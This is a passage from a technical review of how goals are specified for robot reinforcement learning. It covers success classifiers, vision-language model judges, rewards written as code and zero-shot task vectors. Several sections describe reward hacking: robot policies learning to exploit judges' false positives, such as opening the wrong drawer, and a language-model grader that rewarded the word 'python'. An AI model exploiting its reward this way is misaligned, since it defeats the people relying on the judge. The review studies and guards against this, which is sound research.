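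In one of three further tasks with camera images, the robot had to reach an object whose size changed every episode. It learned to do this even though it could never reproduce an example of success exactly, so it had learned a region of goal states rather than a list of them. All the methods struggled with harder image-based tasks.

Without a reward model, the method also lacks a membership function for checking whether a given state is a success, because C predicts whether the agent *will* succeed. Eysenbach and colleagues report that C's probabilities are poorly calibrated, although the resulting policies work well.

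### Success classifiers on recent robots

Later work on real robots has often gone back to a classifier trained in advance, but with better data. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) released *SERL*, a software package that lets users choose between a fixed classifier, VICE and a hand-written reward. They used a classifier for two of their three main tasks, fitting a cable into a clip and moving an object between bins. For the third, inserting a component into a circuit board, they wrote the reward by hand because the gripper held the part rigidly, so the gripper's position was enough to determine success. With 20 demonstrations per task, the robot took 31 minutes to learn the cable task and 105 minutes to learn two policies for the bins, one to move the object and one to put it back. After training, the robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each of the three tasks.

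Its successor, HIL-SERL, adds a person who takes over the controls when the robot is about to make a mistake. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. To train the classifier, an operator steers the robot through about ten attempts and collects some 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes. If the classifier misclassifies some images, the operator collects more of that kind. The final accuracy is usually above 95%, though a classifier that always output "failure" would get 83% on data in those proportions.

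With these rewards, 20 to 30 demonstrations and human corrections, HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on every task, including installing computer memory, assembling furniture and flipping an object in a pan. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took six. Policies that imitated human data averaged about 50%. (For one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the team used only demonstrations, since nobody could usefully correct the robot mid-whip.)

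These results seem to contradict Singh and colleagues' finding that fixed classifiers fail, but the conditions were quite different. HIL-SERL's classifiers were trained on many deliberately collected examples of failure, and its cropped images contained less irrelevant background to exploit. Demonstrations and corrections also kept the robot close to states like those in the classifier's training data, whereas a robot that explores at random from scratch visits much less familiar states. None of the HIL-SERL experiments isolates the classifier's contribution, so it's hard to tell which of these differences matters most.

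Classifiers remain in use. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, describes two examples from 2025. ConRFT fine-tunes robot policies with a binary classifier trained on human-labelled demonstrations. AutoEval uses a classifier to judge the final state of each trial, so that a robot can be tested around the clock without supervision.

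Other recent projects avoid learned rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) allows either a rule or a learned classifier, but uses a rule for every task because training requires an accurate and robust reward. In *RL Token* (2026), a person labels each episode a success or failure when it ends. This avoids classifier errors, but someone has to watch the robot throughout training.

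### When success and failure rise together

A policy can learn to exploit a classifier while also improving at the task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose model that estimates the probability of success from camera frames and an instruction. Before training, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time in simulation and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Training raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward was instead the simulator's own measure of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

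The policies behaved similarly on a real robot, with 120 trials each:

| Reward used in training | Success (%) | Wrong drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| True completion | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer, re-rendered | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Someone who checked it beforehand would probably still have approved it, because successes outscored failures of all kinds 85% of the time. That figure was high because most failures were attempts that barely moved anything, which are easy to recognise.

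Luo and colleagues explain the result by treating training as a reweighting of the original behaviour, in which each outcome's share grows in proportion to exp(reward/β), where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Here is an invented example with β = 0.3:

| Outcome | Share before | Reward | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.80 | 45% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 31% |
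| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 24% |

The correct drawer gets the highest reward, yet the wrong drawer's share of outcomes more than doubles, because both replace low-scoring failures. A false positive can therefore spread even when it scores lower than real success, as long as it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces. In a second task, stacking cubes, the researchers used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not increase them in the other two.

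For a false positive to do harm, the policy also has to be able to find it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders for language models, describes a grader that wrongly rewarded the word "python". Training a model with this grader reduced its share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a false positive occurred only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. By the same logic, a robot classifier that mistakes a blocked camera for success is harmless unless the arm can reach the camera.

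For the drawer task, Luo and colleagues fixed the reward by re-rendering the frames with every object not mentioned in the instruction back in its original place. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and the extra failures disappeared. With a classifier trained for one task, the operator could instead add images of the wrong drawer to the negative examples. Singh and colleagues' query rule should find such images without anyone having to anticipate them, because the classifier scores them almost as high as successes.

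Wan and colleagues note that robotics has no shared test of how easily policies can exploit learned reward functions. They propose scoring the policy before and after training with the classifier that provided the reward and with several others that weren't used to train the policy. If the first classifier's average score rises by 0.3 and the others' by 0.1, the other scores support only a third of the apparent improvement. The other classifiers need different training data, because classifiers trained on the same photographs could make the same mistakes.

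## Describing the goal set in words

A user who has no photographs of the goal and can't write a formula for it can usually still describe it in words. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, argue that a sentence can also express the goal better than a picture. Suppose a robot has to go to a chair next to a tall flowering plant. That description covers both a red chair beside a yellow flower and a blue chair beside a red flower, but a robot given an image of the first scene may not accept the second as the goal. To use the description, the robot needs a model that already connects words with images, such as a large model pre-trained on captioned pictures.

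A vision-language model can score how closely each camera image matches a sentence describing the goal, or answer whether the task is done. A language model can instead write a reward function as code, and a video generator can produce pictures of the task for an agent to match.

### Matching images to a sentence

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training brings the embedding of each image close to that of its own caption. The simplest reward is the dot product of the two embeddings:

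$$r_t = E_I(I_t) \cdot E_L(g)$$

where I_t is the camera image at time t and g is the goal sentence.

Mahmoudieh and colleagues tried this first. CLIP's score for "inverted pendulum" rose as the pendulum came upright, and an agent trained on it did slightly better than one trained on the simulator's own reward. For a yellow object close to a blue one, the score rose as they approached each other but dropped in the image where they were closest. The reward failed on all three tasks that depended on the relative positions of objects. CLIP could identify the objects in an image but not how they were arranged.

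Their solution was to train a new model on spatial captions:

1. Collect images in which the arm and the objects are in random positions.
2. For each object the user might name, find the pixel that contributes most to CLIP's recognition of it.
3. Apply hand-written rules to these pixel positions to produce captions such as "yellow block on the right of red block".
4. Train an image-text model on the captioned images.
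5. Give a reward of 1 if the goal sentence matches the current image better than sentences describing other outcomes, and 0 otherwise.

In simulated pushing, stacking and placing tasks, agents trained with this reward did as well as agents whose reward used the objects' true positions. They also matched VICE, which was given goal images. The method needed no examples of success, but someone had to write rules for nine spatial relations.

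Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, use CLIP without retraining it. They score a state by

$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{goal text}) - 0.3\,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{first image})$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The second term penalises images that still look like the start of the episode. The reward then adds a bonus that switches on gradually as Φ passes a threshold τ:

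$$R = r_{\text{base}} + \beta\,\frac{1 + \Delta\Phi}{1 + e^{-k(\Phi - \tau)}}$$

Here r_base is either Φ or its change since the last step, and ΔΦ is the increase in Φ, or 0 if Φ fell. The constants β and k set the size of the bonus and how sharply it switches on.

The penalty for looking like the start rewards any change in the picture, whether or not it brings the goal closer. These invented numbers are for a robot that has to open a drawer:

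| Image | Match to sentence | Match to first image | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the episode | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.125 |
| Drawer open | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.030 |
| Arm in front of the camera | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.004 |

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 24 frames from six simulated episodes, taken at known stages of completion. It rose on 13 of the 18 steps from one stage to the next. They also had a vision-language model caption each frame and compared the caption with the goal. The best version of this method did about as well, getting 12 steps right, but took about two seconds per frame instead of five milliseconds. Some captions described a peg lying on the table as partly inserted. CLIP also handled the peg poorly, because the peg was only about seven pixels long in its input.

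A simulated four-legged robot learned to reach a target faster and succeeded more often when the CLIP-based reward was added to a hand-designed one in training than with the hand-designed reward alone. This shows that a sentence can help when another reward already defines the goal, but not whether the sentence could define the goal by itself.

### Asking a model whether the task is done

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. One can give it the instruction and pictures of the robot's attempt and ask whether the robot succeeded. Its answer, or the probability it assigns to "yes", serves as a membership function. Unlike a classifier trained for one task, the model can be switched to another task by changing the instruction.

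*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) compared the latest models as judges of recorded robot attempts. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of successes it accepted and the percentage of failures it rejected, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Judge | SO-101 arm (268 attempts) | Eight other settings (459 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3 | 77.8 |
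| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9 | 73.9 |
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| RoboJev's starting model | 88.1 | 79.4 |

The last two judges had an advantage because they saw ten frames of each attempt, while the others saw four. Chen trained RoboJev on 52,598 recorded episodes, some of them from the same SO-101 set-up. The training improved its judgments on that arm, but in the other settings it did slightly worse than the model it started from.

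Chen also collected 200 videos from public datasets and had a person label them. In 65 of them, the person couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded. The judges were correct on about 93% of the remaining 135, but a reward function has to assign a reward to the unclear ones too.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a broader test with somewhat older models, found similar results. It tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%. Other researchers had trained five of the judges specifically to detect robot failures, and all five did worse than the general-purpose models they were built from. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in its original test were failures. On 60 attempts split evenly between success and failure, it labeled 58 as failures.

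Accuracy depended mostly on what the judge had to detect. Judges did well when they only had to identify which object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts are in contact. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to answer "success". In one video the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the judge wrote in its reasoning that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. Navasardyan and colleagues measured the length of reasoning for only one model, and its reasoning was longer when its answer was wrong.

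Some of these errors come from showing the judge irrelevant parts of the picture. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash pick out the part that decides the outcome, then judge the attempt from that part alone. This raised its balanced accuracy from 77.3% to 79.7%, correcting 223 judgments but introducing 160 new errors.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, measured false positives separately. They placed cubes in a simulator, so they knew the true outcome, and photographed each result from four angles. Qwen3-VL-8B judged about 21% of the failures to be successes, and the newer, larger Qwen3.8-27B about 10%. They also asked some judges separately whether the gripper was still holding the cube. A stack counts only after the gripper lets go, but GPT-6 Astra's verdicts on stacking hardly depended on its answer.

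### Having a language model write the reward

A language model can write a reward function once, as code, instead of judging every attempt. The best-known early system is *Eureka* (Ma and colleagues, 2023), which uses GPT-4. The model receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes several candidate reward functions. The system trains an agent on each one, keeps the best, and gives GPT-4 a summary of the training so that it can write better candidates. The resulting rewards beat ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

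Besides the sentence, Eureka relies on a success measure that a person writes for each task, and it uses this measure to pick the best candidate. The measure defines what counts as reaching the goal, which the generated code makes easier to learn. Without the measure, someone would have to read the code or watch the trained agent to find out whether GPT-4's code matched the intended task.

The code is an explicit function, so a user can read and correct it, but it needs named variables such as the cube's position.

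Programs can express more than goal sets, and people's own goals seem to require this. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2025), Davidson and colleagues asked people to invent scored, single-player games in a simulated room, and translated the games into programs. Many of the games depend on a sequence of events. For example, "one point for each ball thrown into the bin from the doorway" can't be scored from the final state, because a ball dropped in from above ends up in the same place. The researchers also built a model that generates new games. Human raters couldn't distinguish the model's games from people's when the model's games were of kinds that participants had also invented.

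### Imagining the result

*RL Zero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses a video generator to turn a sentence describing the behaviour into frames, then replaces each frame with the most similar real observation from the agent's recorded data. A behavioural foundation model, pretrained without rewards, then computes a policy that visits similar states. The user supplies no reward function or demonstrations, and the agent needs no further training for the new task.

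Generated frames are less general than the sentence they depict. "The kettle is on the stove" doesn't specify whether the drawers are open, but every generated frame has to show them open or closed. The agent therefore gets a short list of specific states and has to work out which details matter. If the recorded data contain no state with the kettle on the stove, the most similar observation may show it on the counter.

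### Vague words

Words such as "near" and "tidy" have no exact boundary, so someone or something has to choose one. Mahmoudieh and colleagues wrote rules to do this for their captions. One object is "close to" another if their centres are less than a distance ε apart in the image. "Inside of" uses the same rule with a smaller ε. An object is "in between" two others if its horizontal position lies between theirs, so a block held high above the pair would count.

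A vague word like "near" often does little harm, because an agent can put the cube close enough that anyone would call it near. But an agent that is rewarded for arriving early has a reason to stop at the edge of the region, as soon as the judge accepts the result. The user may disagree with the judge about the states there. She can write "within 2 cm" instead, but the judge then has to estimate that distance from a picture.

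When a vision-language model judges success, rephrasing the instruction can also move the boundary of the goal set. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* by having models score 2,390 recordings of real robots from 1 to 5, using 21,673 rewordings of the instructions. To filter out rewordings that changed the meaning, they used three models, two of which were also among the judges tested. In one example, the same recording got a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

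Rewording an action as a result, or the reverse, usually changed the scores most. With such rewordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) to 61% of the recordings, compared with 30% for GPT-5.1 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two smaller models from *RoboReward* (2026), trained to score robot attempts, did so for only 9% and 11%. However, the recordings came from the same project's benchmark, so these two models were tested on a familiar kind of data. On FailBench, the larger of the two did worse than the general-purpose model it was built from.

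These contradictions are associated with worse choices. Jeung and colleagues had each judge pick the best of 20 attempts at a task. Flash-Lite and Sonnet 4.6 had the same average error, 0.97 points on the five-point scale. But Flash-Lite's picks had an average true score of 3.22, barely above the 3.16 from picking at random, while Sonnet's averaged 3.98. The best possible average was 4.56.

One remedy is to average the scores over several rewordings, which made every judge tested more consistent and more accurate but requires more queries. Another is to train the judge with a penalty for giving different scores to equivalent sentences. For a small Qwen model, this training cut contradictions from 20% to 6% and average error from 1.02 to 0.37, though some of that gain probably came from training on correctly scored attempts rather than from the penalty. A judge can also be consistently wrong,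 for example by always accepting a cube 5 cm away when the user meant within 2 cm.

### Judging a policy that is learning

Benchmarks test a judge on recorded attempts, but a policy in training produces new ones and can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) gives an example in which a robot had to assemble a nut and a vision-language model decided when it had succeeded. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

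The judge's scores may also depend less on the words in the instruction than the user assumes. When Luo and colleagues used Robometer's rewards to train a policy to open the middle drawer, the policy also learned to open the wrong one. When they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer. It seems to have identified that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction named. Training with another judge, RoboReward-8B, had a similar effect, raising success by 5.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

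A judge can miss a larger share of failures even if the policy never trains on its verdicts. Guan and colleagues had a simulated arm put a cube in a tray, and improved its controller using only attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. Qwen3.8-27B watched through a low front camera, but its answers had no effect on training. The table follows one type of failure, in which the gripper holds the cube above the tray floor without letting go:

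| | Before training (%) | During training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 66.8 | 97.0 |
| Attempts that end with the cube held up | 15.9 | 1.8 |
| Share of these failures that the judge accepts | 31.1 | 50.0 |
| Attempts that fail this way and are accepted | 5.0 | 0.9 |

The judge missed a larger share of these failures because more of them were below the tray's rim, which hides the gap under the cube. In a separate test, it accepted 148 of 160 cubes held below the rim and none of 160 held above it. The trained controller still produces far fewer undetected failures, but it is worse for someone relying on the judge to catch the failures that remain. About half of the increase also appeared when Guan and colleagues refitted the controller to all its attempts, successful or not. The experiment used a simple scripted controller, and a neural network policy might not show the same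 shift.

A judge may not have to be perfect if its errors are random. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), a success detector determined when a robot moved on to its next command. Making the detector wrong 10% of the time did no harm, although higher rates of false positives badly hurt performance. These errors were random, so the robot couldn't learn to produce them. But a judge that accepts every cube below the rim makes the same mistake each time, so a robot could learn to exploit it.

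Another response is to make the judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026) found that its judge accepted too many failures when asked for a yes or no, and reduced these errors by requiring a probability of at least 0.8 for "yes". But a judge can also be too strict. In one of three training runs in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), the judge rarely accepted a failure but rejected many successes, and the policy didn't improve. In another run, the judge accepted most successes, and the policy improved at first, then collapsed as a growing share of the accepted attempts were failures. Stopping after 200 steps instead of 500 avoided the collapse.

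Guan and colleagues found the same trade-off when they used a judge to select the attempts the controller learned from. On one stacking task, a threshold of 0.995 rejected about two-thirds of the successes in their test images, and the controller's final success rate was 73% instead of 91%.

Adding a second camera worked better. With only the low front camera, a cube on the table behind the tray can look as if it is inside, and a controller trained on Qwen3-VL-8B's success labels succeeded only 76% of the time. When the model also had to classify a side view as a success, the controller's success rate rose to 94%, close to the 97% reached with the simulator's labels.

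*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) instead reduces the number of questions put to the vision-language model. Its system queries the model only about attempts that resemble expert behaviour, since simpler measures can rule out the rest. This saves computation, but the remaining attempts include the near misses that are hardest to judge.

Luo and colleagues propose using their rule about which failures spread to check the judge before training. The user runs the untrained policy 120 to 512 times, labels each attempt, and looks at whether any type of failure scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The number of labelled attempts is manageable compared with the 5,040 attempts in one training run, but describing the goal in words was supposed to avoid collecting labelled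 examples from the task.

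## Encoding the reward function as a vector

Most of the methods described so far need more training for each new kind of goal. The queries of Vélez García and colleagues and the densities of Nasiriany and colleagues avoid this only for goals in a family that the designer chose beforehand. A more ambitious aim is for an agent to learn in advance how to maximise every reward function its environment allows. The indicator reward of a goal set is one such function, so a user with a new goal set would only have to convert it into a *task vector*, a short list of numbers that the agent takes as input.

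Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, compare behavioural foundation models, which learn from recorded trajectories without rewards, to language and vision models, which learn from large unlabelled datasets and can then do many tasks without further training. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, state that once the reward is known, the agent may not train further or plan by simulating what would happen next. It may only do a modest calculation to find the vector.

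### Why the agent needs a vector

A neural network takes a fixed number of inputs. For a grid of 104 cells, the input could describe a goal set as a list of 104 zeros and ones, but in a continuous space a reward function has a value at each of infinitely many states. An encoder therefore has to turn the reward function r into a vector z, which the policy π(a | s, z) takes as input along with the state s. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is the special case in which z is the goal state.

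Each vector inevitably represents many different reward functions, and the agent behaves the same way for all of them. This is harmless if they all share the same best policy. But if one vector represents both "cube within 4 cm of the mark" and "cube within 10 cm of the mark", the agent can't tell which one the user meant.

### Successor features

*Successor features* build on a list of d features φ(s), numbers that describe a state, and approximate the reward by a weighted sum of them:

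$$r(s) \approx \varphi(s) \cdot z = \varphi_1(s)\, z_1 + \dots + \varphi_d(s)\, z_d$$

The weights are the task vector. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect to collect:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \varphi(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s, a_0 = a, \pi\right]$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights z, then its discounted total is the same weighted sum of the features' discounted totals, ψ(s, a). This gives Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · z. The agent can learn ψ before anyone has chosen a reward.

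Suppose the features divide a table into 10 cm squares, with φᵢ = 1 when the cube is in square i and 0 otherwise. Then ψᵢ is the successor measure of square i. If the goal set consists of whole squares, its vector has a 1 for each of them and a 0 for the rest.

An early version of the method stores several policies with their successor features. For a new reward, it takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy. This already solves the A-or-B problem, where aiming at the easier goal led to the wrong action. With one feature for each of A and B, the goal set has the vector (1, 1). Action 1 scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and action 2 scores 0.6, so the agent correctly chooses action 1. In longer tasks, however, this version depends on having stored a policy that suits the new reward.

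*Universal successor features* remove the stored policies. One network learns ψ(s, a, z) for all vectors, and the policy for z is

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a \; \psi(s,a,z) \cdot z$$

To find z for a new reward, the usual method is least squares, which picks the weights that best reproduce the reward on states drawn from the data:

$$z = \arg\min_{z'} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[(r(s) - \varphi(s)\cdot z')^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_\rho\left[\varphi\varphi^\top\right]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}_\rho\left[\varphi\, r\right]$$

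Here ρ is the state distribution of the data, and E_ρ is an average over it.

When the features are the table's squares, each square's weight is the share of its sampled states that lie in the goal set. A goal circle with a radius of 4 cm in the middle of one square covers about half of that square, so if the samples are evenly spread, the square gets a weight of 0.5 and the others get 0. The agent is rewarded for bringing the cube into the square, but gets no extra reward for moving it from a corner to the centre. If the circle is centred where four squares meet, each gets a weight of about 0.13, and the agent gets the same reward anywhere in the four squares, an area eight times as large as the goal.

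Squares 2.5 cm wide would follow the circle more closely, but a one-metre-square table would then need 1,600 features instead of 100. The features can also be learned, but Di Ventura and colleagues point out that they are usually trained with a separate objective from ψ, so nothing ensures that the features and ψ fit together. They describe a 2026 method, TD-JEPA, that trains both with a single objective.

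### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier developed *forward-backward representations* so that nobody has to supply features. Two networks, F and B, learn to factorise the successor measure:

$$F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s') \approx \frac{M^{\pi_z}(s' \mid s,a)}{\rho(s')}$$

The right-hand side is the discounted number of visits to s′ divided by how common s′ is in the data. (In a continuous space, both are densities.) F describes where the agent will go from its current state under the policy for z, and B describes a state as a possible destination.

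The value of a reward r is the sum of r(s′) over all future visits. Substituting the factorisation gives

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi_z}(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s') \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}\left[r(s')B(s')\right]$$

So the average of r(s)B(s) over the data contains everything about the reward that affects the value. That average is the task vector:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[r(s)B(s)\right]$$

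The policy for a vector z takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z) · z. When z = z_r, this quantity is the policy's own Q-function for r, so the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value and is therefore optimal for r. If the factorisation is exact, this holds for every bounded reward.

Each training update works as follows:

1. Draw a recorded step from s to s₁ under action a, an unrelated state s′ from the data, and a random vector z.
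2. Find the action a₁ that the policy for z would take in s₁.
3. Move F(s, a, z) · B(s′) toward γ F(s₁, a₁, z) · B(s′), since whatever the agent will visit from s₁ it will also visit from s, one step later.
4. Raise F(s, a, z) · B(s), because the agent is in s now.
5. Adjust B so that its components are uncorrelated and equally large over the data, that is, E_ρ[BBᵀ] is the identity matrix.

No step needs a reward, and every recorded step is informative because it reaches some state. Step 5 also means that averaging and least squares give the same vector. If B serves as the features, least squares multiplies E_ρ[rB] by the inverse of E_ρ[BBᵀ], which leaves E_ρ[rB] unchanged after Step 5.

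B can omit state variables that are known not to affect the reward. For example, if the reward will depend only on the cube's position, B can take just those three coordinates as input, although F still needs the whole state. The reward can be any function of the cube's position, linear or not.

### Goal sets as averages

For the indicator reward of a goal set G, states outside G contribute nothing to the average, so

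$$z_G = \mathbb{E}_\rho\left[\mathbf{1}_G(s)B(s)\right] = \rho(G) \times \mathbb{E}_\rho\left[B(s) \mid s \in G\right]$$

The vector for a region G is the probability of G multiplied by the mean of B inside it. If 1% of the data lies in G and B averages (0.6, −0.8) there, the vector is (0.006, −0.008). Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so implementations usually rescale the vector to a fixed length, which removes the factor of 1% and keeps only the direction of the mean.

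As the region shrinks around a single state g, the mean of B inside it approaches B(g), provided B is continuous. Touati and Ollivier use B(g) directly as the vector for reaching g. Their framework therefore encodes single goal states and goal sets as the same kind of object, and a very small goal set gives almost the same behaviour as a goal state. The user can also combine goals by hand. With the vector B(g₀) + B(g₁), their agent went to the nearer of the two targets, and subtracting multiples of B for forbidden states made it go around them.

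Averaging can fail badly if the vectors are too short. Touati and Ollivier show that two numbers are enough to reach any single position on a ring, if B(s) is the direction of position s from the centre and F is the direction of the position after the next move. Picture the ring as a clock face, on which the agent can move one hour either way or stay put. Applying the same formulas to goal sets gives the following results:

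| Goal set | Direction of the mean of B | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 o'clock | 3 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 3 o'clock | 3 |
| 12 and 4 | 2 o'clock | 2, which is not a goal |
| 12 and 6 | none (the mean is zero) | no preference |

An agent that reaches each individual goal perfectly can therefore fail on a set of two goals. Longer vectors solve this problem. In a finite environment, an exact factorisation for all rewards exists if the vector has as many entries as there are state-action pairs, which is 36 on the clock.

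### What the vector leaves out

In larger environments the vector is always too short to be exact. Touati and Ollivier write that "any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0." They expect B to capture broad patterns first and to blur local detail. In a grid maze, an agent with a 25-number vector often stopped right next to its goal, and a 75-number vector made the values much sharper. With about 100 numbers, the method could steer the main character of the video game *Ms. Pacman* to chosen places on the screen. At its best vector length, it matched goal-conditioned agents in that game and on a simulated robot arm. A short vector would blur a goal set with a tight tolerance, because such a goal is a local detail.

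A user can check for this before running the agent, because each vector implies a reward function of its own. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula:

$$\hat r(s) = B(s)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_\rho\left[BB^\top\right]^{-1} z$$

For the clock's goal set of 12 and 4, this implied reward is twice as high at 2 o'clock as at either goal. Comparing the implied reward with the intended membership function on a few states would reveal the mistake.

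A good vector doesn't guarantee a good policy, because F and B are only approximations. Touati and Ollivier prove that, for an indicator reward, an average error of ε in the factorisation lowers the policy's value by at most 3ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.98, guaranteeing a loss below a tenth of the maximum score of 50 would require ε to be at most 0.033. The quantity that F and B approximate averages 50 over the data, so ε must be less than 0.1% of that average. In practice, a less accurate approximation can be enough, but the theorem offers little assurance about any particular trained agent.

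Zheng and colleagues examined the outputs of trained networks. Many of the learned visit counts were negative, which is impossible, and others were far too large. They attribute these errors to networks that are too simple and to the agent's tendency to overestimate the values of actions missing from the recorded data. Making the original networks larger did not help. Their version estimates future values only from recorded actions, keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour and uses more expressive networks. It scored best or nearly best on ExORL and on a simulated kitchen.

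*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) reports that the predicted values in one maze rose as the dataset became smaller and less varied, although the resulting policies did poorly. When Jeen added random noise to the observations that B received, the agent misidentified its task, even though F and the policy still received the exact state. This is a concern for anyone who wants to compute task vectors from camera images.

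### Learning the encoder

A linear encoder gives every state a fixed vector and adds them up. Frans and colleagues replace this sum with a trained network, in a method they call *functional reward encoding*. The encoder learns from random reward functions:

1. Draw a random reward function and 32 random states from the data, and compute the reward of each state.
2. Feed the 32 pairs of states and rewards to a transformer, which outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, and draw the vector z from it.
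3. Draw 8 other states. From z and each of these states, a second network (the decoder) predicts the reward.
4. Train both networks to reduce the squared error of the predictions, with a small penalty on how much information z carries.

Shuffling the pairs in the list doesn't change the result, because the transformer receives no information about their positions and averages its outputs over them. The decoder has to predict rewards for states that aren't in the encoder's input, so z has to capture the reward function and not just the 32 rewards in the list.

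After training the encoder, Frans and colleagues freeze it and train the policy on the recorded data with implicit Q-learning, an existing algorithm that avoids evaluating actions outside the data. Each update draws a new random reward function, encodes it as z, and trains the policy to maximise that reward given z. They freeze the encoder so that the meaning of z doesn't shift while the policy is learning to use it.

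The random functions come in equal parts from three families. *Goal* functions give −1 at every step until the agent reaches a randomly chosen state. *Linear* functions are weighted sums of the state's entries, with most weights set to zero. The third family is small neural networks with random weights. For goal functions, 32 random states would almost never include the goal, so every label would be −1. The training procedure therefore always includes the goal state among the 32.

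### Results of functional reward encoding

Frans and colleagues tested the method in AntMaze, on two simulated bodies from ExORL (a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah"), and in a kitchen where a robot arm has seven tasks, such as opening a microwave. They compared it with forward-backward representations (FB), successor features (SF) and a goal-conditioned version of implicit Q-learning (GC-IQL), which handles only goal-reaching tasks. They also compared it with OPAL, which learns skills from recorded data and had the advantage of trying ten skills in the environment and keeping the best. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over five random seeds.

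| Tasks | Functional encoding | FB | SF | GC-IQL | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, reach a place | 49 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 19 |
| AntMaze, move in a direction | 55 | 5 | 7 | – | 39 |
| Walker, reach a state | 94 | 58 | 100 | 92 | 88 |
| Cheetah, reach a state | 58 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Walker, move at a speed | 34 | 64 | 38 | – | 8 |
| Cheetah, move at a speed | 20 | 51 | 25 | – | 17 |
| Kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 | 59 | 26 |
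| Average over all three domains | 57 | 24 | 18 | – | 33 |

At test time, functional encoding received 32 labelled states per task, while FB and SF received 5,120. Functional encoding still had by far the highest average score, though FB was clearly better at the speed tasks and GC-IQL at the cheetah's goals. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding, because FB and SF ran on older code with a different learning algorithm. Some of their near-zero scores may be due to that algorithm rather than the linear vectors.

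The encoder also has to receive whatever the reward depends on. The speed rewards use physical quantities missing from the recorded observations, so the researchers added these quantities to the encoder's input. The policy performed about as well with or without them.

Frans and colleagues retrained the agent in AntMaze with different mixtures of random functions to find out how much the choice of functions matters. "Noise" tasks assign rewards with a random pattern generator, and "paths" are three hand-designed routes.

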